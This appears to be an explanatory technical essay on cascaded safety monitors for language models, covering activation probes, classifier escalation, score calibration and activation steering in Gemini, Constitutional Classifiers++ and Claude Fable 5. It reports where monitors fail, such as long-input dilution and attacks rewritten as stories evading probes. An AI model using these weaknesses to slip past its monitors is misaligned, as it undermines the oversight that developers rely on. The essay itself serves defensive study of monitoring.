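The language model can't correct a miss if the probe's score falls below the lower cutoff, because the request isn't escalated. On very long inputs, the mean-pooled linear probe missed 99% of attacks, while Flash missed 6%. Dilution lowers the scores of these attacks and many would probably fall below the cutoff, so a cascade built on that probe would lose most of Flash's advantage. The selected probe missed 3% of the attacks, so it is a much safer first stage for long inputs.

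The selected probe did worse on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, missing 42% of them, while Flash missed 21%. The number of these attacks that a cascade catches depends on how many score between the cutoffs, so developers who test a cascade should report the share of each kind of attack that scores below the lower cutoff. Google has deployed probes in Gemini products based on this research, though Kramár and colleagues don't say whether the deployed system is a cascade.

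#### Keeping the probe's score after escalation

Once a request reaches Flash, the Gemini cascade no longer uses the probe's score, so a request just above the lower cutoff gets the same treatment as one just below the upper cutoff. With a calibrated probe, the operator could combine the probe's score with the language model's classification. Suppose the language model flags 80% of attacks and 1% of harmless requests, and its errors are independent of the probe's within each class. If it doesn't flag a request, the odds of an attack fall by a factor of about 5. A request with a probe score of 95% would then still have a 79% chance of being an attack. This calculation would be meaningless with the polarized scores in common use.

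### A probe and a classifier at Anthropic

Cunningham and colleagues do keep the probe's score. In Constitutional Classifiers++, their system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout each answer. If its score crosses a cutoff, the exchange goes to a classifier that they trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller language model. The final decision depends on a weighted average of the two logits:

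z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The system has no upper cutoff, so even an extremely high probe score leads only to a second look. This lets the probe raise many false alarms without inconveniencing users. From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, the team ran the system in a shadow deployment, scoring real traffic without affecting the answers. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%, or about one in every 110 exchanges the probe escalated.

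The table compares the system with three earlier ones. It shows computing use relative to the oldest, and the third column shows the number of serious weaknesses that hired attackers found per 1,000 attempts.

| System | Computing cost | Weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for whole exchanges | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
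| Two classifiers in a cascade | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The probe system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier for whole exchanges. Only part of this saving comes from the probe, since the team had also cut the Haiku classifier's compute to about a third. The flag rate of 0.05% is much lower than the 0.38% Anthropic reported for its first such system, but two systems in the table had lower rates.

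The evidence that the new system is also the most robust is weak. Attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, so the 95% confidence interval for the rate is wide, from about 0.0001 to 0.03 per 1,000 attempts. That range includes the rates of all three other systems.

#### What the weights mean

The influence of the probe and the classifier depends on both their weights and the scale of their logits. Even with almost equal weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, if the probe's logits are spread out twice as much as the classifier's, the probe accounts for about 71% of the variation that the two contribute. In offline tests, Cunningham and colleagues tuned the weight for each pair of classifiers on the test data, and equal weights were nearly the best for a probe and a small classifier.

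A tuned weight already corrects for differences in scale, so dividing the logits by temperatures and tuning again would produce the same ranking. But the weight could become wrong if the developer later retrained the probe with a weaker penalty. The new probe would produce larger logits, which would give it more influence than before even if it ranked exchanges no better.

The weighted average is also a poor estimate of probability. If two monitors have independent errors and calibrated logits of 2 under equal class sizes, Bayes' rule gives a combined logit of 4, or a probability of 0.98. Their weighted average is 2, or a probability of 0.88. This doesn't matter for Anthropic's flag, because the team chose a cutoff and did not interpret the average as a probability.

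Combining the probe with the small classifier works well because they make different mistakes. Their rankings of attack attempts agreed less than those of two external classifiers, and together they blocked more attacks than the two external classifiers combined.

### Routing around the median

McKenzie and colleagues instead rank all texts by probe score and send a fixed share, those ranked closest to the median, to a language model. With a share of 10%, these are the texts from the 45th to the 55th percentile. Their final score is the unweighted average of the probe's score and the language model's score, while the other texts keep the probe's score.

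They chose the median because their probes tended to score too low, so texts that scored 0.5 were not the most uncertain cases. Suppose a probe's logits are all 1.5 too low. Texts with an even chance of being high-stakes then score 0.18, while texts that score between 0.4 and 0.6 have a 75% to 87% chance of being high-stakes. Sending texts in that range to a language model would use the budget on fairly clear cases.

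The median was a reasonable substitute on these test sets because half of the texts were high-stakes. It would work badly if only one text in 1,000 were high-stakes. Almost all the texts near the median would be low-stakes, and the few high-stakes ones would mostly be at the top of the ranking, where the cascade doesn't send texts for a second opinion. McKenzie and colleagues say they would not recommend this method for deployment. With calibrated scores, an operator could instead send the texts whose scores are close to the probability at which the decision changes. The number of texts sent would rise and fall with the number of uncertain cases, so the operator might still need to cap it.

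Calibration matters more for the averaging step, which the researchers say assumes that the two scores have comparable scales. If the language model's logits are too large, its scores move the average too much and can reverse the order of two texts, as in the earlier example of two monitors. McKenzie and colleagues fixed the weights at one half, unlike Cunningham and colleagues, so they could not tune the weights to make up for the difference in scale. They also ranked the averages alongside the unchanged probe scores of other texts, which makes sense only if both kinds of score mean the same thing. Fitting a small logistic regression to the two logits, and a separate map to the probe's scores alone, would put all the texts on one scale.

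Even with uncalibrated scores, the cascade saved a lot of compute. When it sent 40% of the texts to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, it matched the AUROC that model achieved by scoring every text. For monitors that beat the probe on their own, the cascade typically matched their performance with a third to a half of the compute. It did not beat the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, and adding a prompted Gemma-3-1B made the probe's results much worse.

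McKenzie and colleagues treat their probes as a filter. With a cutoff that flagged 1% of low-stakes texts, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model. They suggest cutoffs with false-alarm rates of 20% to 40%. Those rates would be unacceptable if each alarm meant a refusal, but could be reasonable if it led only to another check.

### Rerouting in Claude Fable 5

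Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that can pass a request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at launch that this would happen when a classifier detected a request related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). The system tells users when it switches models, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch.

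The first stage resembles the cascade in Constitutional Classifiers++. According to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, which summarizes the model's system card, one stage screens Fable's internal activations for signs of misuse, and a classifier then makes the final decision on the flagged traffic.

Anthropic has since changed the rules, and its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives the current ones for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

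| Request | Response |
|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as building exploits or malware | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Much dual-use biology, such as virology, toxicology and drug design | Opus 5 answers |
| A few tasks in developing advanced language models | Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Blocked, with no other model answering |

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user didn't write can trigger a switch. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case the conversation pauses instead. Developers who use Fable through Anthropic's API have to set up the switch themselves. The Opus models have their own safeguards, so the second model may block the request too.

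Rerouting is a middle action, like the cautious answer in the earlier three-action example. Rerouting a harmless request inconveniences the user less than refusing it, which justifies a lower cutoff. With the earlier losses of 50 for a false alarm and 5 for a miss, flagging has a lower expected loss than allowing above a probability of 0.91. If rerouting prevented the same harm but a false alarm had a loss of only 10, the cutoff would fall to 0.67. But rerouting prevents only the harm that the stronger model would have added. Opus 4.8 is a safer destination than Fable because it is less capable, even though it is easier to misuse. SC Media reports that Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded in 56.6% of attempts against Opus 4.8 on mostly simple hacking tasks, compared with 5.4% against Fable.

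The same reasoning explains why biology requests that make Fable switch don't make Opus 5 switch. Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable than Fable at the long research tasks that could lead to significant risk. However, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 may still pass requests for exploit generation and penetration testing to Opus 4.8. The severity of a request depends partly on which model would answer it, so an operator who used a severity score would have to adjust it for each model.

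#### Four levels of risk, two outcomes

Fable's cybersecurity classifiers distinguish four ordered categories of use, which Anthropic calls prohibited (such as ransomware), high-risk dual use (exploit development), low-risk dual use (searches of publicly accessible systems) and benign (debugging). The categories reflect both how much harm a use could do and how much it helps attackers compared with defenders.

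The categories could support four different responses, but the classifiers only allow or block requests. They are meant to block everything in the top two categories and allow benign requests. They also block a large share of low-risk requests, and some benign ones, as a "safety margin" against missing dangerous requests. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable than for earlier models.

In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the margin for biology. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in testing. The company describes this as moving the classifier's boundary. To do so, it rewrote the rules that define harmful content, generated new training data from them and retrained the classifier. Changing only the cutoff would have let through whichever requests scored just below the new one.

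### How graded these systems are

Most of these systems turn a continuous score into two or three bands.

| System | Bands for the first score | Score kept after escalation | Calibration reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | Allow, ask, flag | No | No |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Allow, ask | Yes, in a tuned average | No |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Ask near the median, otherwise keep | Yes, in a plain average | Yes, as diagrams |
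| Claude Fable 5 | Allow, ask | Not stated | No |

The three deployed or nearly deployed systems need only the order of the scores, because their developers choose cutoffs and weights from data. This is sound for a fixed policy, where better calibration would not make their decisions more accurate. The only paper in the table that reports calibration is also the one that uses the scores without tuning how they combine.

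None of the four uses a separate estimate of severity to set its cutoffs. Fable comes closest, since the topic of a request determines which model answers, but within a topic, mild and severe requests that trigger the classifier are handled the same way.

### Steering by a measured amount

Steering can respond to a score more gradually than a cutoff does, because the change to the activations can be any size. For a linear probe, an operator can compute the exact step size needed to move the score to a target.

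The probe's logit is z = w·h + b, where w is its weight vector, h the activation and b the bias. Adding a vector of length δ in the direction of w gives

z_new = w·(h + δw/|w|) + b = z + δ|w|

Setting z_new to a target logit z* and solving for δ gives

δ = (z* − z) / |w|

To move a linear probe's score to a target, the operator shifts the activation along the weight vector w by the target logit minus the current logit, divided by the length of w. A negative value means moving against w. This is the shortest step that reaches the target, because movement at right angles to w doesn't affect the logit. If the probe averages over tokens, the operator can add the same vector to every token's activation. A nonlinear probe has no such formula, since the effect of a step depends on where it starts.

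#### The effect of overconfidence

Suppose |w| is 2 and a text has a logit of 8, but the probe's logits are four times too large, so the right temperature is T = 4. The raw score is 0.9997 and the calibrated score is 0.88. An operator wants to lower the score to 0.12, which has a logit of −2. The raw formula gives (−2 − 8) / 2 = −5, a step of length 5 against w. That step lowers the raw score to 0.12, but the calibrated logit is then −2/4 = −0.5, so the calibrated score is 0.38.

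To get a calibrated score of 0.12, the raw logit has to reach T·z*, or −8, so the correct step is

δ = (T·z* − z) / |w| = (−8 − 8) / 2 = −8

The overconfident probe therefore gives a step that is too small by more than a third. The error depends on the target, though.

| Target score | Step from raw logits | Correct step | Calibrated score after the raw step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 5 | 8 | 0.38 |
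| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 0.55 |

The raw step is too small when the target is on the other side of 0.5 from the starting score, correct when the target is 0.5, and too large when the target is on the same side. Extreme targets partly make up for overconfidence. In experiments with RAPTOR, Gao and colleagues steered until the raw score reached 0.9999 or 0.0001. With T = 4, a raw score of 0.9999 corresponds to a calibrated score of 0.91.

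Calibration also may not hold after steering, because a developer fits the temperature on activations from ordinary text and a steered activation may be unlike any of them. A calibrated score of 0.12 after steering therefore does not mean that 12% of the resulting answers will be harmful.

The shortest step that raises the logit by a given amount can move an activation far outside its usual range. Suppose a probe has weights of (1, 1), and the activation's two numbers are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. To raise the logit by 2, the formula adds 1 to each number, which moves the first by 10 standard deviations. Adding 0.02 to the first and 1.98 to the second raises the logit by the same amount but moves them by only about 0.2 and 2 standard deviations. In general, the step that is smallest relative to the activations' usual variation points along Σw, where Σ is their covariance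 matrix.

#### Steering only when needed

A fixed steering vector changes the answers to every request, so one strong enough to make a model refuse attacks also tends to make it refuse harmless questions. Conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee, Padhi and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a refusal vector only if the activation is similar enough to a second vector that represents a condition, such as harmful content. In their tests, models refused many more harmful prompts and still answered most harmless ones. CAST treats the condition as a yes-or-no test with one cutoff and applies the same steering strength to every request that meets it.

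AdaSteer, a jailbreak defense that Zhao, Guo and colleagues proposed in 2025, adjusts the steering strength for each request. It steers along one direction linked to refusal and another linked to harmfulness, and sets the amount for each from the position of the request's activation. It steers more strongly against attacks that are further from the refusal side. In their tests on versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, it resisted several kinds of jailbreak better than other steering defenses, with little loss of usefulness. The response is graded, but its strength is fitted to the model's behavior and doesn't require a calibrated probability of harm.

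The step formula is similarly graded, since a text that has already reached the target needs no step. Texts often had already reached it in the RAPTOR experiments.

#### Scores that move without changing behavior

Moving a probe's score to its target may have little effect on what the model does. Suppose the model's tendency to refuse depends on v·h, where h is the activation and v is a different vector from the probe's weights w. A step of length δ along w changes v·h by δ|v| cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and v. The step has half the effect of an equally long step along v when θ is 60 degrees, and no effect when θ is 90 degrees, even though the probe's score changes by the same amount in both cases.

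A probe can predict harm from features that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. The word "emergency", which caused errors in the high-stakes probe, may be one such feature. Steering to lower that probe's score might mostly remove traces of the word and leave the model's answer unchanged.

Lowering a harm score could also make a model less safe. If the model uses the probe's direction to recognize harmful requests, moving the activation toward "harmless" could make it more likely to comply with them. CAST avoids this problem by using one vector to detect a harmful request and a different one to change the response.

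A developer therefore has to measure the model's answers as well as the probe's score. A basic test compares how often the model refuses harmful and harmless prompts before and after steering, then repeats the comparison with random vectors of the same length. If the random vectors change the refusal rates as much as the probe's direction does, the effect comes from disturbing the activations in general.
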